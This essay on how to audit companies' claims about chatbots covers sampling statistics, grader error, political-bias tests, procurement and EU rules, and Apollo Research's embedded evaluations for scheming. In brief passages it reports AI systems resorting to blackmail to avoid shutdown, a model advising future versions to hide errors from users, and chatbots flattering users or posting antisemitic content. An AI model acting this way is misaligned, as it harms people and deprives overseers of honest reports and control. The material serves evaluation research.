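"Our chatbot does not flatter users" could be restated as the claim in the table if graders can agree on how much praise the work or conduct described in a chat deserves, but they may not agree about a poem. A paired test partly avoids this problem. The auditor submits each of 1,000 poems, business plans and accounts of quarrels in two separate chats, once as the user's own and once as a stranger's, and asks for a score out of ten each time. The company could then claim that "version X scores users' own work, plans and conduct at most 0.2 points higher, on average, than a stranger's". A chatbot that overpraised everyone equally would pass this test, so the company would still need to have some chats graded.

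The claim "Our chatbot is politically neutral" can be checked only if it specifies a kind of neutrality, because people define the word in incompatible ways. One checkable version is "When users ask version X for a speech supporting either main party, its refusal rates for the two parties differ by less than three percentage points." To test this, an auditor could send 1,000 requests for each party, identical except for the party's name. If the chatbot refuses about 10% of them, the margin of error on the difference is about 2.6 points. A measured difference of 0.2 points would then support the claim, because the true difference is unlikely to be more than 2.8 points, but a measured difference of 1 point would not, because the true difference could plausibly be 3.6.

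With only 20 requests for each party, the margin would be about 19 points. A company could run this test on a badly slanted chatbot and truthfully report no statistically significant difference. The claim should therefore require the whole plausible range to be within the limit.

The claim "Our chatbot is not designed to maximise engagement" is about the company's intentions, which leave evidence in its records. A checkable form of it could be "No reward signal used to train version X, and no measure used to approve its release, depended on time spent, messages sent, return visits or subscriptions." The company would list the signals and measures it used, and the auditor would go through the training code and launch records to check that the list left none out.

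This version has a loophole, because other signals can act as proxies for the ones it names. The ratings signal in OpenAI's flattering update did not measure time spent, yet trial users were more likely to come back every day. A company making this claim should also have to disclose any link it has found between its reward signals and how much people use the chatbot. A claim about behaviour would help too, because a chatbot could learn to prolong chats without anyone intending it. An example is "when a user says goodbye, version X tries to prolong the chat less than 1% of the time".

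### How many conversations are enough

Suppose an auditor picks *n* conversations at random and finds no flattery in any of them. If 1% of all conversations contained flattery, the chance of this result would be 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at 299 conversations. A random sample of 299 conversations with no flattery therefore supports the claim that the true rate is under 1%, with 95% confidence.

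The upper limit on the failure rate *p* solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3, so when *p* is small the limit is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Claim | Clean random conversations needed | Grading time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1% | 299 | 25 hours |
| Under 0.1% | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| Under 0.01% | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |

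The 95% means that a chatbot with a failure rate at or above the limit would produce a sample this clean at most 5% of the time, not that the claim has a 95% chance of being true.

The claims in the first two rows are affordable to test but not strict enough for serious harms. The 0.07% of ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania came to about 560,000 people. A chatbot that caused serious harm at that rate would satisfy a claim of "under 0.1%". To study anything so rare, an auditor would have to use software to search very large numbers of conversations and have people check the results.

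A test that allows no failures will also often fail chatbots that meet the limit. If a chatbot flatters users in 0.5% of conversations, half the 1% limit, a random sample of 299 will still include at least one failure 78% of the time. An auditor can make this less likely by taking a larger sample and allowing a few failures, since 473 conversations with one failure, or 628 with two, also support the claim "under 1%".

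The auditor has to choose the sample size and the permitted number of failures in advance. Otherwise the company could discard a bad sample and ask for another. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% has about an even chance of producing at least one sample of 299 with no failures in 14 tries, so the report should mention every sample the auditor drew.

### Why the sample has to be random

The rule of three works only if every conversation is equally likely to be sampled. Suppose 90% of a chatbot's conversations are short and 0.1% of these contain flattery, while the other 10% continue for weeks and 20% of those contain it. The overall rate is about 2.1%. If the auditor tests only short conversations, a sample of 299 will contain no flattery about 74% of the time and will then seem to support the claim that the rate is under 1%. A random sample of 299 from all conversations would contain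 no flattery only about 0.2% of the time.

Alex Mallen, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very difficult to make sure people can learn much from test results about anything beyond the specific settings tested. Questions written by researchers, however many there are, are not a random sample of what users ask, and neither are donated chats. To draw a random sample, the auditor needs a complete list of real conversations, which only the company has.

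Random sampling can give some conversations a higher chance of selection than others. For example, an auditor worried about long conversations can select more of them, then give each one less weight when calculating the overall rate. But the auditor must know how likely each conversation was to be selected.

Conversations from the same person can also resemble each other. If 300 conversations come from 30 users, ten from each, and some users receive much more flattery than others, the 300 might provide only as much information as about 80 unrelated conversations. The upper limit would then be nearly 4% instead of 1%. The same problem arises when a tester asks each of 30 questions in ten slightly different wordings.

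Some tests search for the worst behaviour rather than estimate how often it occurs. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic's researchers let AI models read a fictional man's emails, which revealed his affair and his plan to shut the model down. As Transformer explains, the researchers kept closing off other options until the models tried blackmail. The experiment supports the claim that these models can resort to blackmail in some circumstances, but not claims about how often they would do so in ordinary use. The UK's AI Security Institute criticised many experiments of this type for lacking hypotheses and control conditions.

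### What grading mistakes do to the result

The calculations so far assume that the graders are always right. When there are thousands of conversations to grade, the grader is often another AI model. Suppose 1% of conversations are flattering, and the grader flags 90% of those (its sensitivity) and clears 99% of the others (its specificity).

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 conversations are flattering and the grader flags 900 of them. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 99,000, or 990. In total it flags 1,890 conversations, about 1.9%, and more than half of those flags are false. Even if the chatbot never flattered anyone, this grader would flag 1% of its conversations, so the company could not use the raw count to support a claim that under 1% of conversations are flattering.

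The auditor can correct for this by subtracting the false-alarm rate from the flagged rate and dividing the result by the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. Here, (1.89% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) gives the true rate of 1%.

But when failures are rare, a small error in the specificity can change the corrected rate a lot. If the auditor wrongly believed that the specificity was 98.5%, the corrected rate would be 0.4%, and if they believed it was 99.5%, the rate would be about 1.6%. An error of half a percentage point in either direction could decide whether the chatbot passes. To measure the specificity that precisely, the auditor would need about 1,500 conversations that people had already confirmed were free of flattery.

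If people check every flagged conversation, they can remove the false alarms but not find what the grader missed. In the example, 100 flattering conversations remain among the 98,110 unflagged ones, so a person who read 1,000 unflagged conversations at random would expect to find about one that was flattering.

A clean result is also weaker evidence when the grader misses cases. If the grader recognises only half of all flattery, the auditor needs 598 conversations with no flattery detected instead of 299 to support a claim of "under 1%". A company with a poor grader could therefore look better than one with a good grader, unless the claim includes how the company measured its grader's errors.

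One way to measure sensitivity is to plant known examples and count how many the grader catches. AI researchers do something similar in "auditing games", in which one team trains a hidden flaw into a model and another tries to find it. But planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. A post by Redwood Research argues that neither auditing games nor current tests of what models can do strongly support companies' claims about how reliable their assessments are. One of its examples is Anthropic's conclusion that its model Mythos Preview probably had no unknown tendencies that would increase risk. That conclusion rested on a claim about reliability in which Anthropic was only "moderately confident".

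### Apollo Research's four claims

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has designed an assessment around specific claims. The assessment concerns "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its developers, and does not cover influence on users. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators, outside assessors working inside an AI company, should try to verify or falsify the company's own safety claims.

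Researchers have used "scheming" for several different things, so Apollo narrowed it to one question. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) asks whether models ever try to subvert the methods that developers use to align and control them or their successors. It argues that a developer must be able to make four claims to continue safely:

- Training did not reward subversion.
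- Strong tests and red-teaming suggest that the model has no tendency toward it.
- The model never attempted it while the company was using the model internally.
- The company would detect reasoning that led to it.

The claim about training is similar to the one about engagement, and the evidence for it is in the same kinds of records. Checking the claim about tests requires more judgement, because Apollo has to decide what counts as "strong".

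The word "never" makes the claim about internal use very demanding. Even if a random sample of 2,995 records were clean, the true rate could still be nearly 0.1%, so the evaluators need to search all the records. A search can also miss things, and a clean result is weak evidence if the company's monitoring has low sensitivity. The claim about detection matters because it covers that sensitivity. Linking these two claims is probably the design's best feature, and audits of chatbots' influence could copy it.

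Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months to examine these four areas. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, they will see relevant code, data and training records, and can question unfinished versions of models. Their access covers only agreed claims, specific models and set periods. Those limits specify several of the parts in the table, but Apollo's short public wording of the claims includes no threshold or confidence level.

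According to UA.News, OpenAI found that during training, its model GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions that advised future versions to hide errors from users.

Apollo will publish one report on training and another on the other three claims, and both will list any questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then explain how the removal affects its conclusions. These terms appear in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), by a writer who follows the AI industry closely.

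Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Financial auditors also collect written statements from managers, but under their standards such a statement is not enough evidence by itself.

A company could make a similar set of claims about flattery: that training did not reward it, that strong tests rarely produced it, that it occurred in under 1% of relevant conversations, and that the company's graders would catch most of it. The company would have to state a rate instead of "never", because some flattery is almost inevitable in millions of conversations. OpenAI could not have supported the first two claims for its April 2025 update, because it had added users' approval as a reward and had not tested for sycophancy before launch.

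### What checkable claims leave out

A company that can choose its own claims will probably choose ones that will pass an audit. It could report its refusal rates precisely without addressing whether its chatbot is good for lonely teenagers. Brundage and colleagues acknowledged in 2020 that people cannot verify every important claim. Checkable claims might therefore get most of the attention, just as files get most of it in Power's account of hospital audits.

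Companies may also change their systems to suit the test. A developer could train a chatbot to stop calling users geniuses, and it might still agree with all their bad plans. Financial accounts have similar limits. They do not show whether a company's staff are about to resign, but lenders know this and ask separately. Most chatbot users would not know what an audit had left out.

One remedy is to show how the narrow claims relate to the broad one. Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power do this with a framework called Claims, Arguments and Evidence, which helped inspire Brundage and colleagues. The engineers divide a broad claim into narrower ones, explain how the evidence supports each, and treat anything they assert without justification as an assumption.

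The claim "our chatbot does not exploit lonely people" might rest on training records that show no reward for time spent, and on a random sample of conversations, in which the chatbot rarely discouraged users from seeing friends. It would also rest on the assumption that there are no other important ways to exploit a lonely person. An auditor could check the records and the sample, and tell readers that nobody had tested the assumption.

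In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue that regulators should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, such as that they have considered all the important threats and that a test task is a good substitute for the real one. They concede that developers cannot yet justify many of these assumptions well. Requiring full justification might therefore block almost every claim about effects on people, but disclosure alone would still show readers what the evidence does not cover.

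Auditors can also spend part of their time looking for problems that no claim covers. METR, another of OpenAI's outside assessors, will set its own priorities in examining OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It will look for failures that existing tests and monitors missed. Transluce, a research non-profit that is also an outside assessor, will examine gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

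An open search like METR's cannot by itself show how common a problem is, because the auditor looks where problems seem likely. If the auditor finds that a chatbot makes users feel guilty for leaving, the next audit can include a claim about how often that happens and test it on a random sample.

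## Who decides what counts as neutral, flattering or manipulative?

A company that promises to keep flattery below 1% of chats has chosen both the limit and the definition of flattery. If the definition is too lenient, an auditor can count every case correctly and still produce a useless figure. In financial audits of listed American companies, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private body whose rules the SEC enforces, decides how to value unsold inventory and when a sale counts as revenue, and neither a company nor its auditor can substitute a more lenient rule.

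Accounting rules are also negotiated. In 1993 FASB proposed that companies deduct the cost of staff stock options from profits. Technology companies campaigned against this, and in May 1994 the US Senate voted 88 to 9 for a resolution urging FASB to drop the proposal. The rule FASB issued in 1995 let companies skip the deduction if they disclosed the cost in a note. FASB made the deduction compulsory only in 2004, after Enron's collapse. So criteria for AI systems could be useful even if politics influences them. But in 1995 companies at least had to choose between the same two published methods, and no comparable rule binds AI companies on political slant or flattery.

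### Two companies' tests of political bias

Anthropic and OpenAI each published a test of political bias in autumn 2025. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, mostly from American politics. Each pair has one request from each side, for example one on the Democrats' healthcare policies and one on the Republicans'. The set includes requests for essays, stories and jokes.

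Another AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, graded the answers on three measures: whether both requests got equally deep and helpful answers ("even-handedness"), whether an answer acknowledged the other side ("opposing perspectives"), and the number of refusals. Newer models have since replaced the six that Anthropic tested.

| Model | Even-handedness | Opposing perspectives |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | Under 31% |
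| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% |
| GPT-5 | 89% | Under 31% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% |

Gemini ranked first on even-handedness and Llama 4 ranked last, but Llama 4 acknowledged opposing views more often than Gemini did. The ranking therefore depends on which measure counts as neutrality. Anthropic made even-handedness its main measure, although its own models did better on acknowledging opposing views, so there is no sign that it chose the measure to favor them.

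Anthropic also checked whether the choice of grader mattered. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 about even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed 85% of the time. Consistent graders are useful, but two models trained on similar text might share a bias. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two models disagreed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of answers when one seemed helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked.

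In 2026 Anthropic ran the same pairs on Claude Sonnet 5, which scored within about a percentage point of two earlier Claude models on even-handedness and refused 4.7% of the time. Anthropic had slightly changed how it graded some answers, which also changed the older models' scores. It left Claude Fable 5 out of the comparison because it had not retested that model under the new method, and scores graded by different rules are hard to compare. But according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, the company still ran most of the evaluations of those models itself.

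OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses about 500 questions, with five versions for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. On motherhood, the neutral version is "Are young moms happy?", while in the charged conservative version the user asks why so many young women are "brainwashed" into seeing children as a curse.

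The grader, a version of GPT-5, checks answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, offering political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. OpenAI's older models o3 and GPT-4o scored 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Even the answers OpenAI prepared as examples of objectivity scored above zero. Charged liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

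OpenAI also applied the method to real conversations and estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. That total includes answers about recipes and computer code. If one response in 100 were about politics, up to 1% of the political responses could be biased, and if only one in 1,000 were, up to 10% could be. OpenAI did not publish the share of responses that were about politics.

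The article *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users’ political views* pointed out that OpenAI had not said who wrote the questions. OpenAI also published only a simplified version of the grader's instructions, whereas Anthropic released its questions and grading instructions for anyone to use. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) cites the 2025 evaluation and calls OpenAI a leader in such tests, but gives no newer scores.

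### Measuring flattery

Several of the researchers behind Cheng and colleagues' experiment released ELEPHANT, one of the most detailed sycophancy benchmarks, in 2025. It measures how far a chatbot protects the user's self-image, for instance by validating their feelings, accepting the assumptions in a question or taking their side in a quarrel. It includes 3,027 requests for advice and 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong in all 2,000 cases.

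The researchers tested 11 models, which protected the user's self-image 45 percentage points more often than human respondents did. This comparison treats the human answers as the standard. But Reddit users can be harsher than a good friend or counsellor would be, and comforting someone who is upset is not always a fault, so some of the 45-point difference may be kindness.

Another part of ELEPHANT avoids this problem by giving the model both sides of the same quarrel, each told as the user's own. In 48% of cases, the models told both the person at fault and the person wronged that they were not in the wrong. This is stronger evidence of flattery, because the verdict changed with the speaker while the events stayed the same. ELEPHANT compares models without setting a limit on how often this can happen, but an auditor needs a limit to pass or fail a model.

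### The same answers, two verdicts

Suppose an auditor asks a chatbot to explain why human activity is the main cause of recent global warming, and then to explain why natural cycles are the main cause. The chatbot answers the first request with three paragraphs of evidence. It answers the second with one paragraph on what supporters of that view believe and two on why climate scientists reject it.

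The chatbot argued one user's case and rebutted the other's, so it fails if the criterion is to treat both sides alike and passes if the criterion is to follow the weight of evidence. A chatbot that wrote three equally confident paragraphs for each user would pass the first test and fail the second.

Suppose an auditor uses 100 pairs of requests, and the evidence clearly favours one side in 20 of them. A chatbot that follows the evidence in those 20 and treats both sides alike in the other 80 scores 80% for equal treatment and 100% for following the evidence. A chatbot that always treats both sides alike scores 100% for equal treatment and 80% for following the evidence. If the pass mark is 90%, the first chatbot passes only on following the evidence, and the second passes only on equal treatment.

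One compromise is to follow the evidence on questions of fact and treat the sides alike on questions of value, as both OpenAI and Anthropic try to do. OpenAI penalises one-sided coverage only where "multiple, legitimate viewpoints exist", and Anthropic wants Claude to present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. But somebody has to decide which questions are which. Global warming is fairly easy to classify as a question of fact, and abortion as one where much of the disagreement is about values. Whether a higher minimum wage destroys jobs is harder, because it is a factual question on which economists disagree, and people are likely to see the evidence as more settled when it supports their own side. An auditor could at least ask the company to publish its classification before the test, so that outsiders can dispute it.

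### Is neutrality possible at all?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* that nobody can achieve full neutrality, which they define as not favouring some political viewpoints over others. They give several reasons. The idea of neutrality itself favours certain values, such as tolerance and civility. Moderate views are also political positions, so the middle of the spectrum is not neutral. Saying nothing favours whichever side is already stronger.

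Neutrality is also hard to check, whether an examiner judges a decision by its consequences, which are uncertain, or by its intent, which the examiner cannot observe directly. AI adds technical obstacles because models learn from biased text and from people with opinions. A model's answers also vary, so it can be neutral on average and still be biased in a particular conversation.

The main reply, which Fisher and colleagues accept, is the philosopher Joseph Raz's argument that neutrality can be a matter of degree. A chatbot that writes speeches for one party and refuses to write them for the other is less neutral than one that writes them for both, even if neither chatbot is perfectly neutral. Another reply is that some narrower kinds of neutrality are possible for people who accept the values behind them. The argument about consequences and intent is also weaker against a paired test, because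 an auditor can compare two answers without knowing why the model produced them or how anyone will vote.

Fisher and colleagues propose eight approximations of neutrality, each with drawbacks. For a single answer, a chatbot can refuse, give related information without answering directly, present all reasonable views, or label its answer as biased. Presenting all views can make weak ones look as credible as strong ones. Across many conversations, a chatbot can answer everyone the same way, reflect each user's politics, or come with a public description of its biases. The last is to have many chatbots with different leanings, so that people can choose among them.

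Some of these definitions conflict. A chatbot that reflects each user's politics meets one of the eight, but OpenAI's test penalises amplifying the user's view, and most people would probably call the chatbot sycophantic. A company could choose whichever definition its product already meets.

Fisher and colleagues also had to choose criteria for their own trial. They decided that a chatbot should answer directly, without presenting several sides, when asked about 48 statements based on the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights. GPT-4o did so 64.6% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several views in 68.8% of its answers and avoided the question in another 16.7%. Someone who wanted all opinions treated equally might prefer Claude's answers. Fisher and colleagues call their choice of desired answers subjective.

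### What the US government asks of its suppliers

The US government has written its own criteria for the AI models it buys. President Trump's July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), tells agencies to buy only large language models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles". The truth-seeking principle requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, prioritise accuracy and scientific inquiry, and admit uncertainty. The "ideological neutrality" principle requires them to be nonpartisan tools that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

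One of the order's examples is fairly easy to judge, because an image generator that changes the race or sex of the Founding Fathers gets a fact wrong. Others are harder, because the order counts the use of concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism as DEI, and researchers and politicians disagree about both. A chatbot that summarised the research on unconscious bias might follow the truth-seeking principle and still look ideological to an official who had read the order.

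The neutrality principle is also partly a disclosure rule. Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can easily find out about them. The order says vendors should be able to meet this requirement by disclosing the model's hidden instructions, specifications or test results. A vendor could therefore sell a slanted model if it disclosed the slant, at least under that sentence of the order.

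The budget office's memorandum of December 2025 explains what proof agencies should ask for. According to Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, an agency must request four things:

- a policy on acceptable uses
- a model, system or data card, which usually summarises the training, known risks and test scores
- guides for users
- a way for users to report answers that violate the principles.

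A vendor could supply all four without ever having tested its model for political slant. An agency that wants more may ask for the vendor's own bias tests and methods, such as paired political prompts, but the memorandum sets no pass mark. Agencies should make the requirements "material" to the contract, so that they can end it if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. "Material" is used here in its contractual sense, not as the auditor's threshold for errors. The memorandum expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

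Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, objects that this lets vendors evaluate themselves, although an earlier memorandum on buying AI requires independent evaluation. User complaints also usually go to the vendor. Hickok's organisation had joined others in warning the budget office that xAI's chatbot Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing its claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. The government kept expanding its use of Grok. Hickok is involved in that dispute, but the case shows that a rule against slanted AI also depends on whether officials want to apply it to a particular supplier.

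The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's buying, then tried to turn the principles into a standard contract clause. Its March 2026 draft required contractors to make "commercial efforts" to comply, but Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* pointed out that the draft gave no standard for telling ideological content from a legitimate safety measure. The June draft was stricter and required contractors to "ensure" compliance, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*. It also dropped DEI as an example of dogma, as Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reported.

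The clause that GSA issued on 28 September no longer requires a neutral, nonpartisan tool. Contractors must instead use "reasonable efforts" to make their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). But the government can still run its own automated tests for bias and "unsolicited ideological content", and can suspend use of a model at any time (FedScoop, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). Contractors also have seven days to report a change that materially increases bias, but there is no agreed measure of how much bias there was before the change.

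In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Jessica Tillipman, a procurement specialist at George Washington University, told FedScoop that the changes showed how "unworkable" the original requirement was. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worried that officials could label content they disliked as ideological and refuse to work with the company.

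### The EU's ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act defines manipulation in a way that does not depend on political viewpoint. Since February 2025, Article 5 has banned AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", but only if the technique has the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". It must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and that decision must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher.

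The sponsored books in Salvi and colleagues' experiment show how much this definition leaves out. Hiding the chatbot's intent to promote certain titles was deceptive and probably changed many people's choices. But choosing a different e-book is hardly a significant harm, so the ban would probably not apply. For the same reason, the ban would be hard to apply to everyday flattery or a slight political slant.

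A companion chatbot that made a depressed teenager feel guilty for logging off would be a stronger candidate, but an auditor would still need evidence of what the teenager would otherwise have done. The law also sets no numerical thresholds for "appreciably" or "significant". The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 give examples that help with extreme cases but leave an auditor to decide the rest.

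### Three ways to set the criteria

Lawmakers could set the criteria, as they have for manipulation in Europe. Every company would then face the same rule, and none could choose a definition that excludes its own faults. The main objection, at least to rules on political neutrality, is free speech. Fisher and colleagues point out that the First Amendment to the US Constitution protects companies as well as individuals. In a 2024 case about Florida's and Texas's social media laws, the Supreme Court said the government may not interfere with private speech to create what it considers a better balance of views.

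Courts have yet to settle how far this protects chatbots. In May 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as protected speech. The government also has more freedom as a customer, since refusing to buy a chatbot does not ban it. But a company that wants federal contracts may change the product it sells to everyone. Political criteria can also change quickly. GSA's standard moved from "commercial efforts" to "ensure" to "reasonable efforts" in about six months, under one president. The free-speech objection is weaker against laws that target serious harm, or that require companies to publish test results without dictating the results.

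Alternatively, each company could declare its own criteria, and an auditor could check whether it meets them. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published much of what this would require. Officials would not have to define neutrality, and companies could offer different kinds of chatbot. But a company can choose a definition that suits it, as Meta did when it defined "timely" for its auditor. A chatbot could pass a test of equal treatment by refusing every political question or by giving both sides equally bad answers.

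Auditors have some power to challenge a company's definition, because ISAE 3000 requires criteria to be relevant, complete and neutral. An auditor applying that standard would reject a definition of flattery that counted only the word "genius". The auditor could also ask the company to settle on its definition before the test, explain what it leaves out, and report how competitors score on the same measure. Anthropic has published such a comparison, in which two competitors scored higher. Still, an auditor who depends on the company for fees may hesitate to call its definition inadequate. And if two companies used different definitions, both could pass without the audits showing which chatbot was more neutral.

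The remaining option is to publish several measures side by side. Fisher and colleagues suggest a "political nutrition label" that would describe a model's leanings on economic and social questions separately, with different labels for different countries. The label could also show equal treatment, agreement with the weight of evidence, refusals, and how often the chatbot sides with both parties to a quarrel. The auditor would check that each figure was accurate without deciding which one mattered most. Company accounts similarly show profit, cash and debt, and investors decide for themselves whether the company is worth buying.

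A debate teacher might then choose a chatbot that argues both sides equally well, while a health service might prefer one that follows the evidence. But most users would not read the label, companies would advertise their best figure, and somebody would still have to choose the measures. Fisher and colleagues leave open whether governments, companies, users or others should do that. An imperfect choice of measures would do less damage here than under the other two approaches, because no single definition would decide whether a chatbot passed.

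This is probably the best of the three for political neutrality. It would work better if the measures came from several authors, including some of the companies' critics, and if companies had to publish all the results. A law could require both without defining neutrality. But rules against manipulation and the flattery of children are meant to stop the behaviour, and a label would leave a 13-year-old to look out for it.

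## Is the system that was tested the one people use?

Even an agreed measure of flattery would mislead the public if the auditor applied it to a different system from the one people use. An auditor who counts a company's 10,000 chairs is counting the same chairs the bank lent against, but a chatbot's auditor may have tested a version that the company has since replaced, or settings that few people use. The company may also have given the auditor better answers than it gives its customers, or the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently.

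### Changes to Grok's instructions

A chatbot's answers depend on its model and on the company's hidden instructions, known as the system prompt. Training a new model can take months, but an employee can change the prompt in minutes.

Changes to the prompt that instructs Grok, xAI's chatbot, caused three scandals in 2025. One came in February, when Grok blocked results saying that Elon Musk and Donald Trump spread misinformation, and xAI's chief engineer blamed a former OpenAI employee (Nolan, 2025). Another came in May, when someone changed the prompt at 3:15 a.m. Pacific time and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball or video games. xAI took nearly two days to explain (Newsday, 2025). The company called the change unauthorised, promised to stop employees from editing the prompt without review, and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub,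 a site for sharing code.

Users noticed the May change at once because it was crude. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photo from a dog show, asked Grok "is this true?" and got an answer about white farmers. A change that made Grok describe one politician slightly more favorably could have gone unnoticed for months.

In July an update to other code brought back some old instructions, and Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies. The update was live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). One of the lines xAI blamed told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". xAI had been publishing its prompts for almost two months, but Simon Willison could not find this line anywhere in the published history. Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't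 reveal its system prompt* that xAI updated the public copy by hand.

Publishing a prompt therefore does not prove that the chatbot was using it, but it is still useful. Grok 4, for example, had been looking up Musk's opinions before giving its own. A few days after the antisemitic posts, xAI published the line it had added to stop these searches, so Willison (2025) could quote the exact wording and anyone could test whether Grok's behaviour had changed. A company that publishes a false prompt also creates evidence against itself, because an auditor or a former employee could contradict that specific public statement.

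Of the eight developers in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), only Anthropic and xAI published the system prompts of their leading systems. Anthropic's published prompts covered Claude's website and mobile apps but not the API, through which other companies build products on Claude, and they left out the descriptions of the tools Claude can use. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies that sign it to include the system prompt in a report on each model, but that report goes to the EU's AI Office. An auditor could easily check whether a published prompt is the one in use by copying the prompt from the live servers on several unannounced dates and comparing it with the public version.

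### Facebook's feed during the 2020 election study

The study that gave some Facebook users a chronological feed during the 2020 US election, from 24 September to 23 December, had a similar problem. Andrew Guess and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2023 that the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one.

But Meta changed that feed while the study was running. Around the election on 3 November, it introduced 63 emergency "break-glass" changes, partly to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) used a separate set of Meta's data and found that the share of news article views going to untrustworthy outlets was about 24% lower between the election and early March 2021. They argued that readers could wrongly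 credit Facebook's ordinary algorithm with an improvement partly caused by temporary measures.

If the emergency feed had applied throughout the study and both teams had measured the same thing, a rough calculation suggests that the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 22% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, instead of 41% less. Neither assumption is quite right. The period Bagchi and colleagues identified covers only 51 of the study's 91 days, and they rated news outlets, while Guess and colleagues classified content by whether the user who posted it had repeatedly broken rules on misinformation. A surge of false stories after the election could also have hidden some of the emergency measures' effect.

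The feed may have changed several times during those 91 days. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of the 63 changes, using a leaked congressional memo that Jackson had helped to write. One change pushed posts down the feed in proportion to the probability, estimated by Facebook's software, that they contained hate speech or incitement. Meta ended it in early December and restored it after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January. A similar measure against claims of voter fraud ended on 30 November. The dates and effects of most of the other changes are not public.

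Meta replied that it had been transparent with the researchers about the emergency measures, and both Meta and the academics said the company had no control over the paper's conclusions (Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reproduces the *Wall Street Journal*'s account). Guess and colleagues stood by their findings. They had compared the chronological feed with the algorithm in use at the time, and warned in their paper that a different algorithm might give different results. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much, according to Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation*.

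Nothing suggests that Meta changed the feed to influence the study, and it had an obvious reason to act during a disputed election. Bagchi and colleagues also did not show that the emergency measures altered the study's findings on political attitudes. Their criticism still matters to auditors because the academics had registered their plans in advance, while Meta had no duty to register changes to its algorithm. Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) stressed that the outside researchers were unpaid and fully independent. Knowing this did not help readers identify which feed the researchers had studied, but a dated list of changes could have.

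### Different answers for different users

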